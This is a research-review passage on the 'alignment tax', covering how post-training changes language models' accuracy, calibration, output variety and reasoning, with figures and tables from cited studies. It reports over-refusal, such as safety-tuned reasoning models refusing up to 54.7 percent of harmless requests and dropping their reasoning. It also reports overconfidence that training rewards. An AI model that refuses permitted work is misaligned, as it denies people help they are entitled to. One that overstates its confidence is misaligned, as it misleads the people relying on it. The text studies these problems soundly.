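Comparing two companies' products can't measure the alignment tax, because the products have different base models, training data and sizes, and often different hidden instructions and safety filters. Leike gives the example of OpenAI's image generator DALL·E 2, which launched with stricter safety limits than Stable Diffusion and Midjourney and saw less use. He notes that this is only a correlation, since the products also differed in other ways. Measuring the tax requires a before-and-after pair of models from one training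 process. Olmo 3's intermediate versions provide some pairs, but a helpful-only version usually has to come from the developer.

### Abilities, formats and refusals

The size of an alignment tax depends on the task used to measure it. Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with a variant of DPO, starting from an SFT version, and tested it on three tasks about company filings. Accuracy fell by 0.55 points at extracting details from a passage, 3.52 points at writing a structured command for a search tool, and 30 points at sorting a query into one of five categories. The average loss, about 11 points, is not close to the loss on any of the three tasks. The preference data covered writing style and choice of tool, not safety, so these losses show the cost of preference training rather than of teaching a model to be harmless.

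Many studies rely on tests of knowledge, such as the multiple-choice exam MMLU. *CapTrack* (2026) argues that these miss changes users would notice, so it also tests how a model behaves and how reliably it carries out a task. It found that these groups of abilities change in different ways, which a simple average of the scores hides. It also warns that not every change is harmful. For example, users may disagree about whether a shorter answer is better or worse.

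Researchers choose where to draw the line between ability and alignment. Sun and colleagues count truthfulness among the general abilities to preserve, while other researchers treat it as part of what alignment should improve. Moving one truthfulness benchmark between these categories can change the sign of the measured tax.

A test's format can affect the score more than alignment training does. Askell and colleagues tested the same models with and without a very light form of alignment, a long prompt containing 14 conversations with a polite and helpful assistant. On coding problems, the prompt made small models clearly worse but improved models with 13 and 52 billion parameters. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the prompt slightly lowered scores at every size, but the format of the question affected them much more. Part of any gap between a base model and an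 assistant may come from using a format that suits only one of them, so it's worth testing both in several formats.

Strict scoring can also make a model appear to lose capability when it hasn't. Partway through Yuan's training, extraction accuracy appeared to collapse to 62 percent because the scoring program treated "Item 1" and "1" as different answers. After Yuan corrected for this, accuracy was 99 percent.

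Refusals need similar care. Suppose the test in the invented example had 1,000 questions, and the SFT model answered all of them but the final model refused 30 harmless ones. The final model answered 640 of the other 970 correctly, or 66 percent, which is the same as the SFT model's accuracy on the whole test. The 2-point loss then looks like over-refusal, and the model may well have kept all of its ability.

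To tell whether the final model lost ability, one has to check how the SFT model did on the same 970 questions. If the SFT model got all 30 of the others right, it scored 65 percent on the 970, and the final model has slightly improved. If it got all 30 wrong, it scored 68 percent, and the final model has lost some ability. Either way, a user who received a refusal didn't get an answer, so a report should give both the score on all questions and the score on those the model answered. Giving both also helps separate refusals from lost ability, which need different fixes.

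### How much could be chance

With n questions and a proportion p correct, the standard error of a score is √(p(1−p)/n). For 1,000 questions and scores between 60 and 70 percent, that's about 1.5 points. If the two models had answered separate sets of questions, the standard error of the difference between their scores would be √(1.5² + 1.5²), or about 2.1 points. A measured tax of 2 points would then have a 90 percent confidence interval from −1.5 to 5.5, which is consistent with either a small gain or a loss of 5 points.

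Many papers would describe this result as "no significant difference", which readers may take to mean that alignment did not reduce capability. Yuan set a stricter standard before the main runs, counting an ability as preserved only if the whole 90 percent interval lay within 5 points of zero. Extraction met this standard. The search-tool task didn't, even though its average loss was only 3.52 points, because one of the intervals extended to a loss of 5.31.

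Testing both models on the same questions gives a more precise estimate, because both get the same result on most questions. If preference training turned 50 right answers wrong and 30 wrong answers right on a 1,000-question test, the net loss is 20 questions, or 2 points. The standard error depends mainly on the 80 questions that changed and is roughly √80/1,000, or 0.9 points, which narrows the interval for the tax to between 0.5 and 3.5 points. The loss is then probably real, and probably smaller than 5 points. Readers can't do this calculation if a paper publishes only the two overall scores.

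None of this accounts for random variation between training runs. Yuan repeated the training eight times with different random seeds, and final accuracy at sorting queries ranged from 49 to 77 percent. A researcher who trained only once could have reported a loss as small as 17 points or as large as 45.

### What the loss bought

The easiest way to get a low alignment tax is to do very little alignment, so reports of capability loss should also give the alignment gain. Kim and colleagues measured this gain as the increase in how often the model gives a higher probability to the answer people preferred. They sorted preference pairs by how strongly the reference model already favoured one of the two answers, then trained on different groups. Training on two of the groups produced the same gain, 3.33 points, but one reduced general ability by 0.08 points and the other by 0.84.

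Comparing methods is harder when their gains differ. Kim and colleagues subtract the loss in ability from the gain in preference accuracy, which treats a point of each as equally valuable, though there's no particular reason to. *Value Alignment Tax* (2026) instead divides unintended shifts in a model's other values by the gain. The same ratio would work for lost ability, but it becomes unstable when the gain is close to zero.

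With a trade-off curve, the researcher doesn't have to decide how much lost ability a gain in alignment is worth. The researcher aligns the same model at several strengths and plots ability against alignment at each strength. *Flexible Realignment of Language Models* (2025) uses a method with adjustable strength and provides two points on such a curve for each of two base models. TruthfulQA tests whether a model avoids common misconceptions, and GSM8K consists of school mathematics problems.

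| Model | TruthfulQA, strength 0 → 2 | GSM8K, strength 0 → 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 54.3 → 61.1 | 57.0 → 54.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 56.4 → 61.1 | 82.2 → 65.5 |

The Llama model gained more truthfulness than the Qwen model and lost 2 points in mathematics, compared with 17 for Qwen. With only two measurements of the Qwen model, nobody can tell whether its mathematics score fell steadily or all at once near the end. If the drop came late, a setting of 1 might have preserved nearly all of the score.

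Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, derives a possible shape for the curve. The theory assumes that safety and an ability each correspond to a direction in the model's internal representation, with an angle α between them, and that training can move the representation by at most a distance B. For a change in ability of ΔC, the largest possible gain in safety is

$$\Delta S = \Delta C \cos\alpha + \sin\alpha\,\sqrt{B^2 - \Delta C^2}$$

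If B is 1 and α is 120 degrees, the two directions partly conflict. By the formula, the largest safety gain possible without losing ability is 0.87. The maximum gain is 1, and reaching it reduces ability by 0.5. All of that loss comes from the last 13 percent of the safety gain. A developer who measured only the endpoint would report a heavy alignment tax and might wrongly conclude that safety requires a large loss of ability at every level.

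At angles below 90 degrees, the maximum safety gain comes with a gain in ability, so the tax is negative. (Young describes an angle of zero as an unavoidable trade-off, but with these signs safety and ability rise together and conflict only beyond 90 degrees.) The assumptions are strong, so real models may not follow this curve, but the example shows why any report of the alignment tax should include the strength of alignment.

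### A checklist for a reported tax

1. Which two models does the figure compare, and do they differ only in the training that gets the blame?
2. Did that training include anything to do with alignment?
3. Are there separate scores for each ability, including some far from the training data?
4. Does the loss remain when the layout of the questions or the marking changes?
5. How much of the loss consists of refusals?
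6. Does the confidence interval rule out a loss big enough to matter, and did the researchers train more than once?
7. How much did alignment improve, and what happened at weaker settings?

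## Checking chat models for lost accuracy, calibration and variety

InstructGPT provided the best-known example of an alignment tax. In 2022 Ouyang and colleagues ran it on public language benchmarks and found that ordinary RLHF had left it worse than GPT-3 on several of them. They then trained a second version that kept practising text prediction during RLHF, and it recovered most of the loss. (The name InstructGPT usually refers to this second version.)

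The change was simple. At each step they computed one update from the reward and another from passages of GPT-3's original training data, multiplied the second by 27.8, and applied both. They used eight pretraining passages for every answer the model wrote, which doubled the training time. Contractors liked the two versions about equally. These are the scores of the 175-billion-parameter models, with a few worked examples in each prompt:

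| Test | GPT-3 | RLHF only | RLHF with text prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| SQuADv2, questions about a passage | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP, passage questions that need counting or arithmetic | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English translation | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag, choosing a sensible continuation | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
| RTE, whether a passage supports a statement | 61.4 | 71.1 | 76.5 |

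RLHF alone cost 18 points on SQuADv2 and 13 on translation. Text prediction removed the first loss and about three quarters of the second.

The size of the remaining gaps depends on the prompt. Without worked examples, the second version scored 15.2 on DROP against GPT-3's 27.5. Examples cut that gap from 12 points to 2, so most of it came from a change in how the model answers by default, and the model could still do the task once it had seen the expected kind of answer. A GPT-3 with only SFT did about as badly without examples (15.8), so preference training isn't needed to cause this kind of loss. On translation, however, examples only narrowed the gap from 4.6 points to 3.2. The model may have lost some skill there, but the score counts words shared with a reference translation, so it would also fall if the model had learned to translate more freely.

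Ouyang and colleagues also tried a stronger KL penalty as an alternative. On their 1.3-billion-parameter model, they raised the penalty's coefficient, β, to 100 times its usual value. The reward fell sharply, and performance on SQuADv2 and DROP still didn't recover. This is probably because the penalty only measures drift on the prompts used in RLHF, which came from OpenAI's customers and contained few tasks of this sort. Training on the pretraining text also protects abilities those prompts don't exercise.

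### Gains at larger sizes, and GPT-4's exams

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) at Anthropic got a better result without mixing in text prediction, which they reported in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They applied RLHF to models with 13 million to 52 billion parameters, using people's judgements of which answer was more helpful or more harmful. They compared each model with its base version on seven tests of knowledge, common sense and text completion.

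The small models lost a lot of accuracy. The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better than their base versions when the prompt contained no examples, and about equally well when it contained some. The gains appeared on every test except TriviaQA, which measures factual recall. Bai and colleagues gave "an almost-categorical no" to the question of whether alignment compromises the abilities of large models.

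Their results support a slightly weaker conclusion. If a gain disappears once the base model sees a few examples, RLHF has mostly made existing abilities easier to reach. The reverse happened to InstructGPT on DROP. Size may not fully explain the small models' losses either. Bai and colleagues point out that people gave feedback on answers from 52-billion-parameter models, so the small models learned from judgements of text they would rarely have written.

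OpenAI made a similar comparison for GPT-4. *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives scores on the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams, with worked examples in the prompts. The base model averaged 73.7 percent and the model after RLHF averaged 74.0. Individual exams moved much more:

| Exam | Base | After RLHF |
|---|---|---|
| AP Chemistry | 58.3 | 71.7 |
| US chemistry olympiad, local round | 51.7 | 63.3 |
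| GRE Quantitative | 57.5 | 67.5 |
| SAT Math | 91.4 | 86.2 |
| SAT Writing | 90.9 | 84.1 |
| AP Calculus BC | 66.7 | 57.8 |

GPT-4's gain in chemistry and loss in calculus after RLHF are weak evidence that its knowledge of either subject changed. The calculus exam has 45 multiple-choice questions, so the 9-point loss amounts to four questions. The average across exams is more informative, and it rules out a large general loss on multiple-choice questions. OpenAI didn't make the same comparison on essays and other free responses, because its way of prompting for them probably favoured a model that follows instructions.

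All three comparisons involve models from 2022 and 2023, and mostly short questions with one right answer. They leave out much of what people now use chat models for.

### What recent post-training damages

*CapTrack*, from March 2026, is much broader, combining 28 benchmarks. Its experiments used seven Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 4 to 80 billion parameters. The SFT data contained 60,000 examples and the DPO data 126,000 pairs. About half of each dataset came from law or medicine, and the rest was general.

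The starting models were finished assistants, so the results describe the cost of a further round of training. They are percentages of the starting score. A fall of 29.4 percent from a score of 80, for example, is a loss of about 24 points. For the legal data, some of the changes were:

| Ability or habit | After SFT | After DPO instead |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, mathematics and code | Gemma −11.3%, Llama −4.3%, Qwen stable | largely unchanged |
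| Reasoning | Llama −8.2% | Llama −1.2% |
| Work in languages other than English | as low as −29.4% (Llama) | about −9% |
| Length of answers | Gemma −39.3%, Llama −35.8%, Qwen −3.4% | −6.7% at most |

SFT caused most of the loss. In a run that used the same amount and mix of data and the same training settings for both methods, SFT lowered the average by 12.7 percent and DPO by about 2.5 percent. When DPO followed SFT, it sometimes restored lost abilities. Llama's score for following instructions was down 13.5 percent after SFT but only 1.7 percent after both. This counts against the idea that preference training is the main threat to a model's abilities, although the methods were used to adapt models to legal work, not to make them safe.

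Some losses, such as shorter answers, are changes in default behavior. After SFT, Gemma's willingness to attempt tasks with missing information fell by 54.9 percent. *CapTrack* counts that as a loss, but a user may prefer a model that declines to one that guesses. The drop in performance in other languages is harder to excuse, because it appeared on tests of competence and nobody wanted it. Standard tests can also miss it. After training on legal data, the 80-billion-parameter Qwen model gained 0.4 percent on a hard knowledge exam and 0.7 percent on instruction following, while its performance in other languages fell by 16.4 percent. DPO also made Llama models less safe, reducing their refusals of unsafe requests by 7.1 percent.

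Replacing the legal data with general post-training data didn't consistently reduce the losses, so the specialised subject doesn't explain them. Larger models weren't consistently less prone to losses either, a less reassuring result than that of Bai and colleagues.

The details of Yuan's experiment, from November 2026, suggest why preference training cost a small model 30 points at sorting queries and almost nothing at extracting details. Ordinary DPO compares the total log-probability of two answers, which depends heavily on their length. Yuan used a length-normalised version, which takes the average per token:

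$$\ell(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here |y| is the number of tokens in answer *y*. A second term in the loss rewards the model for keeping the preferred answers likely.

The training set had only 549 pairs. In 378 of them, the preferred answer was about 200 words of financial analysis and the rejected one was a shorter version without the figures and dates. The other 171 taught the model to choose the right search tool. None of the pairs in either group resembled the sorting task, where the correct output is a single label such as COMPANY_DEEP_DIVE. Training adjusted 0.034 percent of the model's parameters, but sorting accuracy still fell from 94 to 64 percent.

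Some of that was a formatting problem. By the end, 10.6 percent of the outputs were invalid labels that the model had made up, such as TOTAL_REVENUES_2023_Q2. Software that allows only the five valid labels would prevent this, but accuracy would reach only 74 percent even if every invented label became a correct answer. The larger problem was that another 25.8 percent of outputs were valid labels for the wrong category. Worked examples in the prompt might correct some of those, but Yuan didn't test this, so it's unclear how much of the ability is really gone.

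With three tasks and one small model, the experiment can't establish why the sorting task got worse while the task of extracting details from a passage survived. Training on long prose may damage short-answer tasks that the preference data leaves out, but the data left out both of these tasks. The extraction task may have been protected because at least half of its questions concerned companies and sections of filings that the preference pairs had drawn on.

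Both studies had their models always output the most likely next token. This makes scores repeatable, but it hides any change in the probabilities that leaves the most likely token the same. For example, if post-training raises the probability of a model's most likely answer from 60 to 99 percent, the test score doesn't change.

### Confidence that outruns accuracy

Calibration depends on those hidden probabilities. A model is well calibrated if, among all the answers to which it gives a 70 percent chance of being right, about 70 percent are right. The usual test sorts answers into bins by confidence and computes the expected calibration error:

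$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\,\text{accuracy}_b - \text{confidence}_b\,\big|$$

where bin *b* holds *n_b* of the *N* answers. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions. On half of them it is 60 percent confident and right 60 percent of the time, and on the other half it is 90 percent confident but right only 70 percent of the time. The first half contributes nothing and the second contributes 0.5 × 0.2, for an error of 0.1.

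GPT-4 was an early example of a model losing calibration in post-training while its average exam score barely changed. Before post-training, the probabilities it assigned to the options A to D on MMLU questions closely matched how often those options were correct. OpenAI's plot shows a clear mismatch after post-training, which its report says "hurts calibration significantly".

A multiple-choice letter is easy to check, but a chat model usually answers in sentences. In *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025) therefore sampled 50 answers to each question and grouped those with the same meaning, so that "Paris" and "It's Paris" counted as one answer. They took the largest group's share of the answers as the model's confidence. If 35 of the 50 answers mean Paris, the model is 70 percent confident in Paris.

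Nakkiran and colleagues ran more than 650 such evaluations at Apple, on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters and on questions from trivia and mathematics. Base models that answered directly were nearly always well calibrated, even the smallest ones. Post-trained models were often miscalibrated, and typically overconfident. To see which stage was responsible, they compared three versions of Mistral 7B. The base and SFT versions were better calibrated than the version with DPO added, which was significantly overconfident.

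The arithmetic of the two kinds of training explains much of this. Take a type of question on which the model's best guess is right 60 percent of the time, and let *q* be the probability the model gives to that guess, with the rest going to the one alternative. In text prediction, the average loss is

$$-0.6\log q - 0.4\log(1-q)$$

which is lowest when *q* is exactly 0.6. If the model were more confident, it would pay heavily for the 40 percent of cases in which the other answer turned out to be right. Now suppose training instead gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The average reward is

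$$0.6q + 0.4(1-q) = 0.4 + 0.2q$$

which keeps rising until *q* reaches 1. The best policy is to give the likelier answer every time, so a model that is right 60 percent of the time ends up looking certain. A KL penalty stops it short of complete certainty but still pushes it in that direction.

Nakkiran and colleagues turned the first half of this argument into a theorem. A model is perfectly calibrated exactly when no simple adjustment of its confidence would reduce its prediction loss. They assume that pretraining finds any such adjustment that is easy to learn. An adjustment is easy to learn only if the model can predict the distribution of its answers before it starts writing, which it usually can't do when it must first work through a long calculation. As the theory predicts, even base models were poorly calibrated in mathematics when they reasoned step by step, so post-training isn't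 the only cause of poor calibration. The base models were underconfident, since their most common answer was almost always right but only slightly more common than the alternatives.

People's preferences can add to the problem. *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs* (2024) reports that reward models tend to score an answer higher when it expresses high confidence, whatever its quality. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that most benchmarks give "I don't know" zero points, the same as a wrong answer. A guess with a one-in-four chance of being right scores 0.25 points on average, so training a model to do well on the benchmark teaches it to guess rather than admit it doesn't know. The paper also notes that post-trained models are more confident in an answer when the conversation presents it as their own than when a user proposes it.

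A model's stated confidence can differ from the probabilities it assigns to its answers. OpenAI told InstructGPT's contractors to reward humility, and the model learned to hedge on simple questions, such as what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin. A model asked the same question 50 times can add "it's hard to be sure" to every response and still give the same answer every time.

Researchers disagree about which stage of post-training harms calibration. *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) found that SFT damaged it significantly and that RLHF then changed it little, which is nearly the opposite of the Mistral result. The two results can be reconciled, because SFT uses the same kind of loss as pretraining but that loss favours accurate confidence only on text like the training examples. The 2023 experiments went through a set of machine-written instructions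 three times, and a model that has nearly memorised a small set of answers learns to be certain. The paper also found that narrow synthetic data did more harm.

Most of the lost calibration is probably recoverable. *Temperature scaling* divides the model's raw scores by a single number before converting them into probabilities. It doesn't change which answer ranks highest, so accuracy on a multiple-choice test stays the same. *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models* (2025) tested this on four preference-trained models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and found that it improved their calibration. If adjusting one number can repair much of the damage, post-training can't have erased the model's information about which answers are doubtful. In the same paper, further training designed for calibration worked better than temperature scaling. *Post-Training Large Language Models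 via Reinforcement Learning from Self-Feedback* (2025) also improved calibration, using reinforcement learning, with no loss of accuracy in mathematics or on multiple-choice tests.

Rescaling a model's confidence by a single number can't correct both underconfidence and overconfidence, though. Nakkiran and colleagues found that post-trained models reasoning step by step were underconfident on school mathematics and overconfident on competition problems. People using a chat window can't rescale the model's confidence, so they get the miscalibrated default.

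### Fewer kinds of answer

Overconfidence and lack of variety are nearly the same thing when measured by sampling. A model that gives the same answer 49 times out of 50 is showing high confidence if the question has a right answer, and little variety if it doesn't.

InstructGPT already showed this narrowing of a model's probabilities. Ouyang and colleagues gave the models pairs of sentences that differed in, for example, whether a mechanic was "he" or "she", and measured the entropy of the probabilities assigned to the two sentences. Entropy is 1 bit when both are equally likely and 0 when one has all the probability. On one such test GPT-3 averaged 0.74 bits, which for a single pair would be a split of 79 to 21. SFT alone reduced it to 0.50, or 89 to 11. RLHF gave 0.62, and RLHF with text prediction gave 0.74 again. They used the test to look for bias, but the results also suggest that training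 on text prediction during RLHF keeps a model's probabilities spread out.

Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues (2023) compared SFT with RLHF on summarising and following instructions in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity*. RLHF models coped better with inputs unlike their training data, and their advantage grew as the inputs became less familiar. They also produced much less varied text than SFT models. Because the comparison is with SFT, the result concerns preference training itself and not post-training in general. A developer who goes back to SFT for variety may therefore lose some reliability on unfamiliar inputs.

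Preference training can reduce variety even when people only slightly prefer one answer to another. Suppose the reference model is equally likely to describe time with a familiar metaphor or a fresh one, and 55 percent of people prefer the familiar one. Under the Bradley–Terry model, that preference corresponds to a reward difference of 0.2. With β at 0.1, the optimal RLHF policy multiplies the odds of the familiar metaphor by exp(2), or 7.4, so it appears in 88 percent of answers.

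In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 26,000 real requests that have many good answers and tested more than 70 models on open-ended requests. In one test, they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, 50 times each. Nearly all the answers fell into two groups, a larger one describing time as a river and a smaller one describing it as a weaver. Models from different companies often wrote strikingly similar text. However, these were mostly finished chat models, so the study can't show how much of the similarity comes from alignment. Some of it could come from shared training text, since companies pretrain on much of the same web text and many train on text written by one another's models.

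West and Potts (2025) compared base and aligned models more directly in *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity*. When asked for a random number, aligned models favoured 7. In rock-paper-scissors, where any pattern helps the opponent, they became almost fully predictable in some situations. Their poems tended to be pleasant rather than original. Base models did better on all these tasks, and models with higher scores on common benchmarks tended to do worse.

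Some of the lost variety comes back with a different prompt. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) asked aligned models to write several answers and state a probability for each, instead of asking for one answer repeatedly. This increased variety in creative writing by a factor of 1.6 to 2.1, so the models evidently can still give other answers but seldom do. Changing the wording of a question may help too. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) found that phrasing affects the answers of Llama 2's chat version more than those of its base version, so repeating a single phrasing understates how much a chat model's answers can vary.

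### Whether users want the variety back

A good reply to these criticisms is that users want less variety. Someone who wants to know the capital of France doesn't want a different city one time in ten. Much of a base model's variety consists of mistakes, changes of subject and imitations of bad web pages, and the purpose of post-training is to remove them. A drop in total variety is therefore not evidence of harm. That evidence has to come from tasks where several different answers are good, or where the user needs the spread of answers itself.

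In creative writing, the reply is partly right. A person who asks for one poem may well prefer the pleasant one, and the raters who trained the model apparently did. But a rater compares two answers to one prompt and can't see that thousands of other people are getting the same river image. Each choice can be sensible even if few people would choose the overall result. A novelist who wants ten different openings will notice the problem. Prompting recovers a good part of the variety, so the problem looks more like a poor default than a missing skill, at least for users who know to ask.

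The reply fails when models simulate survey respondents. Some researchers use language models to estimate how a population would answer a poll. If 60 percent of people support a policy, a model that always answers "support" will match a randomly chosen person 60 percent of the time. A model that answers "support" 60 percent of the time will match only 52 percent of the time (0.6² + 0.4²). The first model is more accurate but useless as a poll, because its answers show unanimous support. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) describe an extreme case in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, in which an OpenAI model trained with human feedback expressed more than 99 percent approval of Joe Biden. Asking a chat model to estimate the percentages directly may work better than polling it repeatedly, but the researcher then has to check separately whether the model's stated knowledge of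 public opinion is accurate.

One might expect the clearest harm in repeated sampling, where a programmer asks for many solutions, runs tests on all of them and needs only one that works. Imagine 100 problems and two models. The first has a 30 percent chance of solving each problem on any attempt, and the second always solves the same 40 and never solves the rest. With one attempt per problem, the first solves about 30 and the second solves 40. With ten attempts, the first solves about 97, because its chance of failing a problem ten times in a row is 0.7¹⁰, or about 3 percent, and the second still solves 40.

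Bai and colleagues worried that RLHF, which had reduced the variety of their model's output, would leave it solving fewer problems when allowed many attempts. To test this, they took a 52-billion-parameter model already trained on Python code, applied their usual RLHF, which included almost no code, and counted how many programming problems it could solve within a given number of attempts. For a fair comparison, they tried ten sampling settings for each version and kept the best. The RLHF model solved more problems than the base model at every number of attempts up to 100, so enough variety remained, at least for a chat-style RLHF run and problems of that difficulty. The gains were modest, and the base model did slightly better than the RLHF model when the base model's prompt included a couple of examples of good code.

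## Checking reasoning models for lost problem-solving ability

Much of a reasoning model's skill at mathematics, science and programming depends on its chain of thought. Alignment training can therefore harm such a model in an extra way, by changing that reasoning or causing the model to skip it.

The best-known evidence comes from *Safety Tax*, in which Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned s1.1-32B, a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model. Another team had made that model by training Qwen-32B-Instruct, an ordinary assistant, on worked reasoning. Huang and colleagues used SFT, with five passes over 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals. They tried two kinds of refusal. In the short kind, the chain of thought is always "I should not answer this question!" The long kind, from the SafeChain dataset, has several paragraphs of reasoning about the request before the refusal. Each run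 took at most 15 minutes on eight processors.

They then tested the models on AIME24 (competition mathematics), GPQA (multiple-choice science questions at PhD level) and MATH500 (mathematics problems of mixed difficulty). For safety, they asked 1,000 new harmful questions and had a moderation model judge the answers. All figures are percentages:

| Model | AIME24 | GPQA | MATH500 | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
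|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-32B-Instruct | 16.7 | 40.4 | 65.2 | 40.8 | 16.7 |
| After reasoning training (s1.1-32B) | 40.0 | 58.6 | 91.6 | 63.4 | 60.4 |
| Then short refusals | 13.3 | 35.4 | 48.8 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| Or long refusals | 30.0 | 51.5 | 87.4 | 56.3 | 30.8 |

### Reasoning training had already reduced safety

The first two rows show a loss in the opposite direction. Reasoning training added 22.6 points of accuracy but raised harmful answers from 16.7 to 60.4 percent, so the later safety training was partly repair work. Two other reasoning models made from the same Qwen assistant also gave more harmful answers than it did, at 50.7 and 29.5 percent. (Some of the harm is mild. One of the example questions asks for a Spanish swear word.)

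*SafeChain* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports something similar in a larger model. It compared a 70-billion-parameter DeepSeek reasoning model with the Llama assistant that DeepSeek had built it from. An automated judge more often found the original assistant's answer safer. But the judge preferred the reasoning model to Llama's base model 76.6 percent of the time, so reasoning training had removed only part of the earlier alignment.

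Thinking itself seems to cause some of reasoning models' unsafe answers. Qwen3 models have a switch that turns the chain of thought on or off without changing the weights. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) found that turning it on raised the share of unsafe answers at all four model sizes they tested. The share rose from 47.1 to 52.8 percent for the smallest model and from 18.3 to 20.0 percent for the largest, which has 8 billion parameters, though the increase for the largest could be chance.

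Jiang and colleagues went further and forced DeepSeek's models to begin with an empty chain of thought. For a 7-billion-parameter model, safe responses on one test rose from 36.4 to 99.7 percent. Some of that gain is automatic, because the test also counts harmful material in the chain of thought, which an empty one can't contain. When the DeepSeek models reasoned as usual, 22.4 percent of their responses combined an unsafe thought with a safe answer. Even so, the 7-billion-parameter model could evidently still refuse, though it usually didn't after thinking at length.

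Reasoning training doesn't always make models less safe. *Finding and Reactivating Post-Trained LLMs' Hidden Safety Mechanisms* (2025) describes the loss of safety as frequent, but *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) reports that reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards preserved safety. In *What Matters For Safety Alignment?*, Li, Zhen and colleagues (2026) tested 32 open models. The three safest were reasoning models, but DeepSeek's distilled models, which learned by imitating a larger reasoning model, were consistently less safe than the models they started from.

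### How many questions the model lost

AIME24 has only 30 questions. The reasoning model answered 12 correctly (40 percent), the version with long refusals answered 9 (30 percent), and the version with short refusals answered 4 (13.3 percent). The two versions therefore answered three and eight fewer questions correctly than the reasoning model.

Because the average gives each test the same weight, those three questions account for 3.3 of the 7.1 points lost with the long refusals. MATH500 is better evidence, because the model went from 458 correct answers to 437. Even if one treats the two results as separate samples, the 90 percent confidence interval for the loss runs from about 1 to 7 points. On GPQA the loss was larger, at 7 points, but the scores correspond to a test of 198 questions and the interval runs from −1 to 15. The long refusals therefore probably caused a small loss, though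 the evidence comes from a single training run.

Ten minutes of fine-tuning on the short refusals clearly reduced the model's problem-solving ability. It answered 214 fewer questions correctly on MATH500 alone and scored below Qwen-32B-Instruct on all three tests (on AIME24 by a single question), so the fine-tuning had cancelled the whole benefit of reasoning training.

Huang and colleagues repeated the experiment on the two other reasoning models, using only GPQA to measure ability:

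| Model | Measure | Before | Short refusals | Long refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | GPQA accuracy | 55.6 | 40.4 | 54.5 |
| | Harmful answers | 50.7 | 6.3 | 42.1 |
| LIMO-32B | GPQA accuracy | 49.5 | 34.9 | 41.4 |
| | Harmful answers | 29.5 | 1.2 | 30.5 |

Training on the short refusals lowered scores by about 15 points each time. After training on the long refusals, the DeepSeek model answered two fewer questions correctly and LIMO answered sixteen fewer. LIMO was no safer afterward, so its loss is hard to describe as a tradeoff for safety.

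Huang and colleagues suggest that the difference arose because a DeepSeek model had written the SafeChain answers, so they were closer to what the DeepSeek model in the test would have written. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) found that the loss grows with the mismatch between the training text and the model's own writing.

### Refusing without thinking

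Huang and colleagues concluded that the conflict between reasoning and safety "seems to be an unavoidable trade-off" when safety training comes after reasoning training. Their results suggest a narrower problem. Both datasets teach the model to refuse, but the one with short refusals lowered its reasoning score by 31 points, compared with 7 for the other. The main difference is that the short refusals also teach the model to stop thinking.

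Those 1,000 examples all have the same one-sentence thought, and none contains a harmless question, so the data fits the rule "don't think" as well as it fits "don't think about harmful requests". A model that learned the first rule would answer competition problems without working them out and score about as well as a model with no reasoning training, which is roughly what happened.

If this is right, most of the loss comes from the refusal examples used in training, and better examples could prevent it. A loss caused by a real conflict between safety and reasoning would remain however the refusals were written.

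Lower accuracy alone can't prove that a model has lost problem-solving ability, because it might have refused some of the mathematics problems (over-refusal). Telling the two apart requires the length of the model's thoughts and the number of refusals on the benchmark questions. Over-refusal is a serious possibility. In *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models*, Zhang, Loye and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model on refusals without any harmless examples, and it then refused up to 54.7 percent of harmless requests that sounded dangerous. Adding 100 harmless examples reduced this to 12 percent or less.

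The experiment also involved no preference training or KL penalty. It shows that SFT on badly chosen refusals can severely damage a reasoning model's problem-solving ability, but by itself it provides very little evidence about RLHF or DPO. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that their findings may not apply to reinforcement learning.

### Why SafeChain's developers found little loss

Jiang and colleagues had reported a month earlier that training on their SafeChain dataset preserved reasoning ability. To build it, they had DeepSeek's 70-billion-parameter reasoning model answer each of 50,000 requests five times, and kept a request only if a safety classifier judged all five answers safe. The final dataset has 40,000 requests with one answer each, and 55 percent of the requests are harmless.

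They also made a comparison set in which GPT-3.5, an older chat model, answered the same 40,000 requests without a chain of thought. They used each set to fine-tune two DeepSeek reasoning models. LiveCodeBench consists of recent competitive programming problems, and the last column gives the share of safe responses to harmful requests:

| Model and training | MATH-500 | AIME24 | LiveCodeBench | Safe responses |
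|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, before | 83.4 | 40.0 | 39.3 | 36.4 |
| 7B, SafeChain | 83.6 | 33.3 | 39.6 | 53.4 |
| 7B, answers without reasoning | 79.4 | 33.3 | 14.5 | 95.2 |
| 8B, before | 86.6 | 16.7 | 40.4 | 46.6 |
| 8B, SafeChain | 83.2 | 43.3 | 40.5 | 62.3 |
| 8B, answers without reasoning | 70.0 | 16.7 | 17.4 | 98.1 |

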